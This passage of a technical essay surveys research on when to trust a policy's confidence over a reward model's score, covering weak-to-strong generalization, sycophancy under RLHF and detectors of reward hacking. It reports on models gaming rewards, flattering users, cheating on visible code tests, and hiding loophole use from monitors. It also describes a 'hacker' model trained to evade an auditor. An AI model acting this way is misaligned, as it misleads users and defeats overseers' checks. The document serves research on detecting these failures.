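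Even after training, a model may be very unlikely to generate an answer that it scores above the alternatives. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies models that score answers with DPO's reward, the log-ratio of trained to base probability. It proves that such a model can reliably score correct answers above wrong ones after raising the correct answers' probability by no more than a constant factor. For example, if a correct answer's probability rises sevenfold from one in a billion and the wrong answers' probabilities don't change, the model ranks the correct answer first but will still almost never produce it. The paper supports the proof with an experiment in which Pythia-1B learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) without learning to generate them. A low text probability is therefore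 weak evidence that a model would reject the answer if asked.

### Strong students and weak supervisors

The best-known experiments on when a model should overrule its source of training labels come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

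$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task:

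| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, all turned into yes-or-no questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
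| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The confidence loss lets the student keep an answer that contradicts its label. For a yes-or-no question, let $f_w$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and $f$ the student's. The student's training target is

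$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat f$$

where $\hat f$ is 1 if $f$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" 20 per cent and the student gives it 90 per cent, which is above the threshold. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 80 per cent, so the student barely moves. Ordinary training would have pulled it towards 20 per cent. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student's predictions had little influence until it had begun to learn the task.

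The results fit the two-sided calculation. The confidence loss helped most when the student was far stronger than the supervisor, and did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. Burns and colleagues also tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities, which is the way to combine two calibrated and independent judgements on balanced questions. This target beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did worse than the confidence loss, possibly because a student trained on its supervisor's labels no longer makes errors independent of the supervisor's.

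The threshold also used outside information, namely that the datasets were evenly balanced. It moved so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as "yes". No such information is available for open-ended answers. The student's existing knowledge did the least to correct its labels in preference prediction, the task closest to a scorer's job.

### When the student can copy the mistakes

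Burns and colleagues then kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. In one test, they trained linear classifiers on internal features of a GPT-4-family model, using science questions. When the supervisor saw only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce every mistake, and it did little better than its supervisor. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student couldn't predict the mistakes and became substantially more accurate than its labels.

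In another test, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions. Students learned this error much faster than the errors of a real weak model. In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's opinion on whether the answer was correct and asked what the student thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss.

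A student's confidence is useful when the supervisor's mistakes look like noise to it, but much less useful when they follow a rule it can learn. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though they were trained to match the labels. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervision, because language models learn from human text and may be able to predict human errors much more easily than those of a small model.

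*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) relies on the same idea to show that a student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors. In the paper's example, the teacher is a pair of rules that label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy the rules exactly and learn nothing else, but one that works from a representation of each sentence's meaning treats similar reviews alike. To reproduce the wrong label on a review that uses "incredible" sarcastically, the second student would also have to mislabel many similar reviews that the rules got right.

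### A theorem about disagreement and improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two still disagree after training. The result concerns the prediction of numbers. Let $t$ be the true value for an input, $w$ the supervisor's prediction, and $s$ the student's prediction once it has fitted the supervisor's labels as closely as it can. Then, averaging over inputs,

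$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(w-t)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]$$

Suppose there are two equally common inputs, 1 and 2, and the student can only learn to multiply its input by a constant. The true values are 1 and 2. The supervisor predicts 2 both times, so its mean squared error is 0.5. The constant that best fits these labels is 1.2, so the student predicts 1.2 and 2.4. The student's mean squared disagreement with the supervisor is 0.4, and its mean squared error is 0.1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the disagreement.

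The proof relies on two assumptions. The student must be able to represent the truth, and the set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in it. Start by splitting the supervisor's error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w-t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w-s)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w-s)(s-t)\big]$$

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. Imagine moving the student a small fraction $\eta$ of the way from $s$ towards $t$. Convexity guarantees that the student could have learned this blend. Since $s$ was already the closest fit to $w$, the move can't reduce the distance to $w$:

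$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w - s - \eta(t-s))^2\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[(w-s)^2\big]$$

If we multiply out, divide by $\eta$ and let $\eta$ shrink to zero, we get $\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-t)] \ge 0$, as required. Geometrically, $s$ is the point in the student's set nearest to $w$, and the angle at $s$ between the directions to $w$ and $t$ is at least a right angle.

The gain was close to the disagreement in tests on artificial data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews. If the assumptions roughly held, this was the expected result, because the students were linear functions of fixed features, for which the angle is exactly a right angle and the inequality becomes an equality.

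If the student can't represent the truth, the disagreement can reflect the student's error instead of the supervisor's. If the true values in the example were 2 and 2, the supervisor would have no error, and the disagreement of 0.4 would be entirely the student's mistake. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal when they swapped the two models' roles. The disagreement then matched the amount of accuracy lost, and the graphs were mirror images of the originals.

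They also found that the larger network isn't always the stronger one. After pre-training on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each, an eight-layer student was stronger than its two-layer supervisor. With 5 tasks of 250 examples each, the two-layer network learned better features than the eight-layer one. A developer who trusts the policy over a reward model just because the policy has more parameters could be trusting the weaker model.

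### Why the theorem does not cover a base model

The theorem concerns the disagreement that remains after the student has been trained to match the supervisor as closely as it can. A base model has never trained on the scorer's ratings, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model is more accurate the more it disagrees with the scorer. In the example, an untrained student might multiply by 3 and predict 3 and 6. Its disagreement with the supervisor would be 8.5, and its error would be 10, twenty times the supervisor's.

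A base model's log-probability also depends on how predictable the text is, so much of its disagreement with a reward comes from length and wording. A second reward model, built from the policy and fitted to the scorer's ratings, would match the theorem more closely. The ratings it failed to fit might be the scorer's mistakes, provided that the policy's features could represent true quality.

Later work relaxed several conditions of the theorem. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also proved a similar result for blends of $k$ strong models when the student's set of functions is not convex, with an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*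 (2025) derives a related bound that doesn't need convexity. These extensions still concern a student trained on its supervisor's labels.

Without such conditions, disagreement has no fixed direction. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for classification that

$$\big|\, d(t,s) - d(t,w) \,\big| \le C\sqrt{d(w,s)}$$

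where $d$ is an average KL divergence and $C$ is a constant. A student that closely matches its supervisor can be neither much better nor much worse. A large disagreement permits a large gain, but it permits an equally large loss.

Yao and colleagues found a similar limit for calibration. For yes-or-no questions, their bound implies that if the average divergence between student and supervisor is 0.01 nats, the two models' calibration errors can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. A student that copies a badly calibrated supervisor therefore becomes badly calibrated too. In their experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models on harmlessness comparisons, larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for current models. It is still a reason to measure a strong model's calibration before relying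 on its confidence.

### Using confidence as the reward

If a model's confidence were good enough evidence, developers could train on it without a scorer, and several groups have tried this. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) reviews methods that reward a model for certainty or low entropy. One of them, EMPO, measures entropy over meanings, so it doesn't penalize a model for wording the same answer in different ways, but it needs a second model to determine which answers mean the same thing. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcing a model's high-confidence outputs improved its reasoning without external supervision.

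Such training can improve accuracy because it makes a model's most common answer more common, and for many questions that answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. On the other 40 it gives the same wrong answer 70 per cent of the time and the right answer 30 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is 54 per cent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60 per cent. If the right answer is instead the most common one on only 40 of the questions, accuracy falls from 46 to 40 per cent. In both cases the model becomes completely certain of every answer, so its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are right.

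A second approach uses a reference answer but no verifier. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that it then gives the reference answer. VeriFree and RLPR, both from 2025, work this way. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) identifies a failure it calls posterior-reward collapse, in which the rewards for different pieces of reasoning become too similar to tell them apart. Good reasoning might at first lead to the reference answer with a probability of 0.8 and poor reasoning with a probability of 0.3. If these later become 0.99 and 0.97, the reward hardly indicates which reasoning to reinforce. The paper proposes training on examples where the model is still uncertain and adding a penalty that accounts for posterior concentration.

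The paper also cites a finding by Welch and colleagues that, in models that handle both images and text, the probability of an answer can come to reflect whether it fits the reasoning the model has just written rather than whether it is correct. A model may then be confident in a wrong answer only because it fits that reasoning.

Training can fail faster when one model both writes and grades the answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly every answer on every item of a checklist. With a separate verifier, the policy can raise its reward only by producing answers that the verifier already rates highly. If the policy and verifier share parameters, the model can also raise its reward by rating its existing answers more generously, and the ordinary objective does not favour real improvement over this. In the paper's experiments, self-verification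 without a stabilising measure could make the model worse at the task.

Training with a reliable external verifier can also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. The paper builds on a method by Damani and colleagues that has the model state its confidence and also rewards it for calibration. Under a squared-error penalty, for example, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time loses 0.21 on average if it states 70 per cent confidence, but 0.30 if it claims to be certain.

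These results suggest taking the confidence estimate from a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on the disputed reward. If training has used confidence as a target or rewarded confident guesses, high confidence may be a result of that training.

### Whether the errors are independent

The calculations above treated the number of shared errors as a variable. In practice that number is likely to be high, because a reward model often starts as a near-copy of the policy. *Soft-SVeRL* adds that a model may also be most overconfident as a verifier on the answers it produces most easily.

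Using another language model as judge may not solve the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) found that LLM judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. Low perplexity means that the judge assigns the text high probability. A judge from the same family as the policy will probably assign high probability to much the same text as the policy does, so it will tend to overrate the policy's typical answers.

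This bias weakens agreement as evidence, but it also makes a high score on an improbable answer better evidence than the same score on a probable one. Suppose a judge adds one point to any answer it finds familiar and makes no other error. If it gives two answers an 8 and only one is familiar, the familiar one should have scored 7. Scorers also tend to make larger errors on unusual answers, which has the opposite effect, and the balance between the two could differ from judge to judge.

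### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is false, is a good test of these ideas because a user's stated belief can bias both the policy and the scorer toward the same error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on a reward makes sycophancy worse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its replies. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over the replies that correct the user. Under the best policy for the KL-regularised objective, the share of agreeing replies changes by

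$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

So agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. With weak optimisation, this happens when agreeing replies have a higher average reward, but with strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the base model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy which is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is almost immune to the effect. This would make confidence a real protection against a faulty scorer, but only while optimisation is weak. The table shows what happens if every agreeing reply gets one unit more reward than every correcting reply:

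| Base model agrees with the false belief | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 69% |

At the weaker setting, the confident models hardly change, but at the stronger one, the reward is worth 10 nats, which outweighs even a starting probability of one in 10,000. Real training would approach that optimum slowly when the policy starts out confident, because it would rarely sample an agreeing reply at first.

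The scorer's preference for agreement comes from its training data. Raters may favour a reply that feels supportive, or they may hold the same misconception as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, which developers could test by having someone else rate them. A widespread misconception will also be common in pre-training text, so the policy and scorer can learn the same error from different data.

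A reward model can favour correction on average even when a majority of raters favour agreement. Suppose people prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is plainly absurd. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing reply are about −0.09, so a reward model that fitted these preferences would favour correction on average.

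To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

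The measurement also predicted the effect of optimisation. As $n$ increased, best-of-n sampling chose sycophantic replies more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. So the same scorer can make a policy more truthful on one question and less truthful on another, and an average accuracy would not show this difference.

If developers can detect agreement reliably, they can subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest one that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

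$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the table's example, this is exactly the one unit of extra reward. The penalty returns agreement to the base model's rate, so it is only as good as the base model. They did not test the penalty in training and note that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Counting the errors on both sides

Researchers can directly measure how much a policy's confidence is worth by evaluating the same answers with both the policy and the scorer, independently checking which answers are correct, and counting how often each errs alone and how often both err together. Burns and colleagues came close by measuring separately how often students agreed with their supervisors' correct and mistaken labels, but those students had already trained on the labels. Researchers would need the same count for a base model and a reward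 model it has not yet been trained on.

A developer could check this with a manageable number of questions. Checking 200 disagreements would show how often the policy is right, to within about 6 or 7 percentage points. At the disagreement rate in the first example, finding 200 disagreements takes about 770 questions. The developer would also need to check some agreements to see whether the two sides tend to make the same errors. Among 500 agreements, about 14 would be wrong if the errors were independent, and about 37 if both sides erred together on 6 per cent of all questions.

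The count should be done separately for each kind of question and level of confidence, since a policy that is reliable at 99 per cent confidence on arithmetic may be unreliable at that confidence when a user has suggested the answer. Repeating the count with a scorer built from an unrelated model would show how many of the shared errors come from common pre-training. Methods that search for mislabelled data by finding labels a confident model rejects need the same figures. Another count after training would be useful, because the policy's answers will have moved towards whatever the scorer overrates, and the scorer may judge them less accurately than before.

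## Tests that locate the error without new labels

Counting the errors made by the policy and by the scorer takes hundreds of independently checked answers. Before collecting them, a developer can run tests that need little more than the policy, the scorer and some computing time. These tests usually don't prove where the error is, but they can rule out some explanations and show which answers a person most needs to check.

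### Recomputing the conflict

The developer should first check whether the conflict is real. Length and wording can both make a good answer improbable, so the developer should compare log-probabilities per token, or only between answers of similar length. If the conflict then disappears, it was an artefact of the measurement.

Paraphrasing tests for the effect of wording. A language model rewrites the answer in, say, 20 ways that keep its claims and its length, and the developer records the reward and log-probability of each version. Suppose the original has a log-probability of −60 and a reward of 3:

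- If the rewrites have log-probabilities around −40 and rewards around 3, only the original phrasing was improbable.
- If their rewards average 0.5, the scorer was rewarding a phrase or a format in the original.
- If they stay near −60 and 3, both numbers reflect the content, and the conflict needs further tests.

A small fall in reward after paraphrasing is normal, because answers picked for their high scores tend to be overrated. The rewriting model will also drift towards wording to which it assigns high probability, so the developer should paraphrase a rival answer with the same model and compare the two sets of paraphrases.

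### Changing the question or the answer

A scorer that judges correctness should lower the reward when a change makes an answer wrong and keep it about the same when it doesn't. Suppose a developer puts the courteous reply naming Cyril Ramaphosa after a question about the president of Kenya. The reply is now wrong, so its reward should fall sharply, and if the reward barely changes, the scorer was rating the reply's manner.

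The same change tests the policy. If the reply becomes much more probable after the South African question than after the Kenyan one, the policy associates the reply with the South African question, and the low total may come from wording. If the probability hardly changes, the policy may not have learned the answer. But any South African name would fit the South African question better, so swapping Ramaphosa for Mbeki within the reply is a more precise test of whether the policy has learned the answer.

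*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies such tests to reward models for mathematics. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured how much each score changed when they altered the input. Deleting the question changed the scores least, while deleting the reasoning and leaving only the final answer changed them much more. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question or swapping it for another.

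Deleting the question from the reward model's input also made little difference to best-of-n sampling. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4 per cent on four maths benchmarks without a reward model. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions raised the average to 66.5 per cent, or to 66.1 per cent when the reward model did not see the question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 16 solutions were attempts at the same question and the reward model could rank them without being given it. A solution also often repeats the question's important facts. The large effect of changing the question's numbers suggests that the reward models do compare the solution with the question when they have both. This effect is the right response if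 it lowers the scores of solutions that were originally correct, but the researchers measured only the size of each change in score, not its direction.

For a single disputed answer, changing a number or name in the question is more informative than deleting the question. It also keeps the input natural. A solution with no question is unlike anything in the scorer's training data, so its score may change only because the input is unfamiliar.

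### Comparing independently trained scorers

If a high score is an accident of one reward model's training, other reward models should not repeat it. For *Towards Reliable Alignment* (2024), Banerjee and Gopalan trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, using the same settings and the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. The ten gave very different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman.

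Some of that spread may be meaningless, because only the gaps between a reward model's scores matter. If one model scores two answers 5 and 3 and another scores them 1 and −1, the models agree completely, since both put the first answer 2 points ahead. Developers should therefore compare the gap between two answers' scores, or each answer's rank among the others.

When scorers rank two answers in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about which is better. Agreement is much weaker evidence. Write the error of scorer $i$ on an answer as

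$$e_i = b + u_i$$

where $b$ is the error that all the scorers share and $u_i$ is the scorer's own. The spread among scorers reflects only $u_i$. If ten scorers all overrate an answer by 2 units and their own errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, they will seem to agree closely. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of their own errors to about 0.09 but leaves the shared error at 2.

Scorers trained on the same comparisons will learn the same biases from them. Banerjee and Gopalan also froze the underlying layers of their models to save computing time, so all ten relied on the same features and would have missed anything those features failed to capture.

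Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how much an ensemble of reward models reduces reward hacking. Training Llama-3.1-8B against one reward model raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent, while training against the average of several raised it to 49.8 per cent. In a coding task where the model could cheat on visible tests, the cheating rate rose from 3.8 to 56.9 per cent with one reward model and to 40.6 per cent with the ensemble. The ensemble therefore prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy and less than a third of the increase in cheating.

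A second scorer is most useful if it was trained from a different base model on different preference data. If such a scorer agrees with the first, the high score deserves more trust, and the policy is the more likely source of the error.

### Asking the policy to judge the answer

A policy can sometimes recognise a correct answer that it would almost never write. In the experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, a small model learned to verify routes that it could not produce. Judging an answer may take only a choice between "True" and "False", which can be easier than getting every token right. The developer can therefore show the policy the question, the improbable answer and a more probable rival, and ask which is better and why. Asking in both orders would reveal a bias towards whichever answer comes first.

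If the policy prefers the answer to which it gave a low probability, that probability is weak evidence against the score. The policy may rarely use that wording or be unable to find the answer without help. If the policy instead points out a specific mistake, such as a wrong date or an invalid step, the scorer is the more likely source of the error, and anyone can check the mistake.

The usefulness of the policy's judgement depends on how accurately it judges answers of that kind. The developer can measure this on questions that already have answer keys. Suppose the policy accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Its acceptance triples the odds that an answer is correct, and its rejection divides them by seven. If it accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 85 per cent of wrong ones, its acceptance hardly changes the odds.

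Judging an answer can be as hard as generating one. One way to check a decoded message is to encode it again, but in McCoy and colleagues' tests GPT-4 usually failed to encode even probable sentences correctly. A policy that shares the scorer's errors may approve an answer for the same bad reason the scorer did. Like any confidence estimate, the judgement should come from a copy of the policy that hasn't been trained on the disputed reward.

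### Looking inside the scorer

Two answers can get the same score for different reasons, and the scorer's internal activity may reveal the difference. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model called InfoRM to make such differences visible. It compresses each answer into a short internal summary and calculates the reward from the summary alone. Training maximises

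$$I(S;Y) - b\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is a pair of answers, $S$ is the summary, $Y$ is the person's choice between them, and $b$ sets the balance between the two terms. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours summaries that predict the choice, and the second penalises any further detail about the answers.

The researchers then measured how far an answer's summary $s$ was from the summaries of the answers that the policy gave before reinforcement learning:

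$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (s-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of those earlier summaries and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as large if it is unusual for that feature. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on the first and 5 on the second.

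Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were far from the earlier answers, while ordinary answers from the trained policy stayed close. An unusually large distance therefore suggests that the error is in the scorer. Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in standard reward models, so a developer would have to train InfoRM to use the test. They flag an answer if less than 1 per cent of the earlier answers would be expected to have a distance that large, so the test would also flag about one ordinary answer in 100.

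They also added the distance as a penalty in training, with varying benefit. For Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, a policy trained with InfoRM and no penalty won 29.7 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 37.8 per cent. With the distance penalty, it won 33.9 per cent and lost 27.1 per cent. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and also labelled the hacks by looking for common patterns. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about hacks that GPT-4 would miss, or about good answers of an unfamiliar kind, which might also be outliers.

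Beigi and colleagues trained a separate network, the auditor, to estimate from a standard reward model's internal activity whether a high-scoring answer is genuine or an exploit. A second language model, the hacker, supplied the training examples of exploits. It was rewarded for scoring highly and for evading detection by the auditor, which learned to recognise new exploits as the hacker found them.

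Some of the hacker's high-scoring answers were good, so the researchers needed a way to pick out the suspicious ones. For each prompt they had a preferred answer and a rejected one, and they ranked the hacker's answer by

$$S = (1 - C)\, G$$

$G$ is the hacker's reward minus the preferred answer's, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, inside the reward model, with the direction from the rejected answer to the hacker's. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. If $G$ is 2, a hacker's answer scores 0.2 when $C = 0.9$ and 1.8 when $C = 0.1$. The second answer is more suspicious because its extra reward came from differing from the rejected answer in an unusual way.

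The researchers tested the auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The table gives each group's average score, where a higher score means an answer is more likely to be good.

| Method | Genuine answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor, reading the reward model's activity | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's scores are similar because the researchers selected answers that scored above 0.85. The auditor's result suggests that the reward model's internal activity contained information about the exploits that was missing from its final score.

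The auditor can also reduce the reward during training. The researchers multiplied each reward by the auditor's score raised to a power. With a power of 2, an answer that the auditor scores at 0.89 keeps about 79 per cent of its reward, and one at 0.21 keeps about 4 per cent. This works only if rewards are positive, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero would help a bad answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced sycophancy to 36.4 per cent and cheating on the coding task to 18.4 per cent, both well below the ensemble's figures.

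The auditor's flags are less reliable when exploits are rare. Suppose it wrongly flags 7 per cent of genuine answers and misses 9 per cent of exploits, which is close to the reported error rates for sycophancy. If 1 per cent of high-scoring answers are exploits, only about 12 per cent of its flags will be correct. Even those error rates may be optimistic, because they imply that the auditor ranks a genuine answer above an exploit at least about 85 per cent of the time, and the paper elsewhere reports about 82 per cent. The two sets of figures presumably come from different test answers.

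The method also relies on labels, since the researchers checked its examples of genuine answers against known results. An auditor trained on sycophancy could detect excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from cheating on code was weak. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that the auditor may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. An ensemble trained on the same data would miss those errors too.

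### Measuring how little reasoning earns the reward

A model that exploits a loophole often doesn't need to solve the problem, even if it writes out a convincing solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this into a test called TRACE, which has four steps:

1. Take the model's written reasoning and cut it off after, say, 10 per cent.
2. Make the model give its final answer at once.
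3. Repeat this several times and average the reward from the scorer under suspicion.
4. Do the same at later cut-off points, and calculate the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning used.

If a model can earn an average reward of 0.9 after the first 10 per cent of its reasoning, the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning used is about 0.81. If it needs 80 per cent of its reasoning to reach the same reward, the area is about 0.18. An answer counts as suspicious if its area is above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning. The test uses the proxy reward throughout, so nobody has to know the right answer.

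Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks. In one maths task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. Models learned to use these loopholes while writing ordinary-looking reasoning. For example, a model might work through the problem and then add a minus sign to its answer.

The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a second language model that read the full reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both methods by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the cheating and most of its flags are correct. In a test on maths problems with and without the disguised answer, TRACE approached an F1 of 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

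TRACE can also help find the loophole. The researchers divided answers into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished the questions in each. The model correctly identified the problem numbers. Grouping the answers by the monitor's verdicts did not reveal them.

If a model can earn the reward on a hard question with very little reasoning, the scorer or the prompt probably has a flaw, though on an easy question the model may not need much reasoning to answer correctly. Training can also lead a model to pad its reasoning, which raises its TRACE score even when it isn't exploiting a loophole, so Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the trained and original models on questions known to have no loophole. They expect that a model trained to keep its TRACE score low would learn to conceal its use of a loophole until the end of its reasoning. They tested only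 simple loopholes that they had planted themselves, and they expect real ones to be subtler.

### Measuring departure from an earlier policy

In the TRACE experiments, the KL penalty and reasoning length rose similarly whether or not a model was cheating. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026), a small study, looked more closely at departure from the reference model. In Wordle, the player has six turns to guess a hidden five-letter word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The flawed proxy rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones, while the true reward depended on solving the game quickly.

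The study's author trained an honest policy and recorded 2,000 of its games, with random exploration 15 per cent of the time. The question was how much these records reveal about a new policy. Each recorded game gets a weight $w$, the probability of its moves under the new policy divided by their probability under the recording policy. The effective sample size, as a share of the $n$ games, is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}$$

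The first measure equals 1 if all the weights are equal, and $1/n$ if one game has all the weight. A low value means the new policy plays very differently from the recording policy. The second measure is the share of the new policy's moves that the recording policy would almost never choose except through random exploration.

| New policy | Effective sample size | Share of very unfamiliar moves |
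|---|---|---|
| Similar to the recording policy | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, but did not learn to hack | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Much better at the game | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse on both rewards | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Higher proxy reward, true reward unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Three hacking policies | 0.00 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

With the cut-off at 0.05, the effective sample size flagged all three hacking policies, but also the policy that had become much better. The second measure separated them because the better policy, though it played very differently overall, mostly chose words that were plausible under the recording policy, and the hacking policies often didn't.

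The separation was imperfect. The effective sample size flagged the policy whose true reward hadn't changed, and that policy also made many unfamiliar moves. The author first classed it as a hacking policy, then withdrew that verdict when two repeat runs showed almost no change in true reward. The author also compared one hacking policy with a harmless policy at a similar distance from the recording policy. None of six measures based on the weights met a preset criterion for tracking hacking rather than distance.

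This study used a single seed and a model with half a billion parameters and only 156 possible words, so its results are at most suggestive for larger systems. Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, and the author created the hacking policies by training on a scripted player's moves. The study measured departure from the recording policy instead of the base model, although both came from the same starting point. The author notes that a policy could hack using familiar moves or improve using unfamiliar ones, but did not build either kind.

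The final check has to measure true reward, because the share of games solved can rise while true reward falls. One of the hacking policies solved 64.5 per cent of its games, compared with 53.0 per cent for the starting model, but it took longer to solve them, and its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

### Training with doubtful scores and labels

Developers can also use such evidence during training, without settling each case. GARDO, He and colleagues' method for image generators, penalises departure from a reference model only where the score looks doubtful. It measures doubt by comparing ranks:

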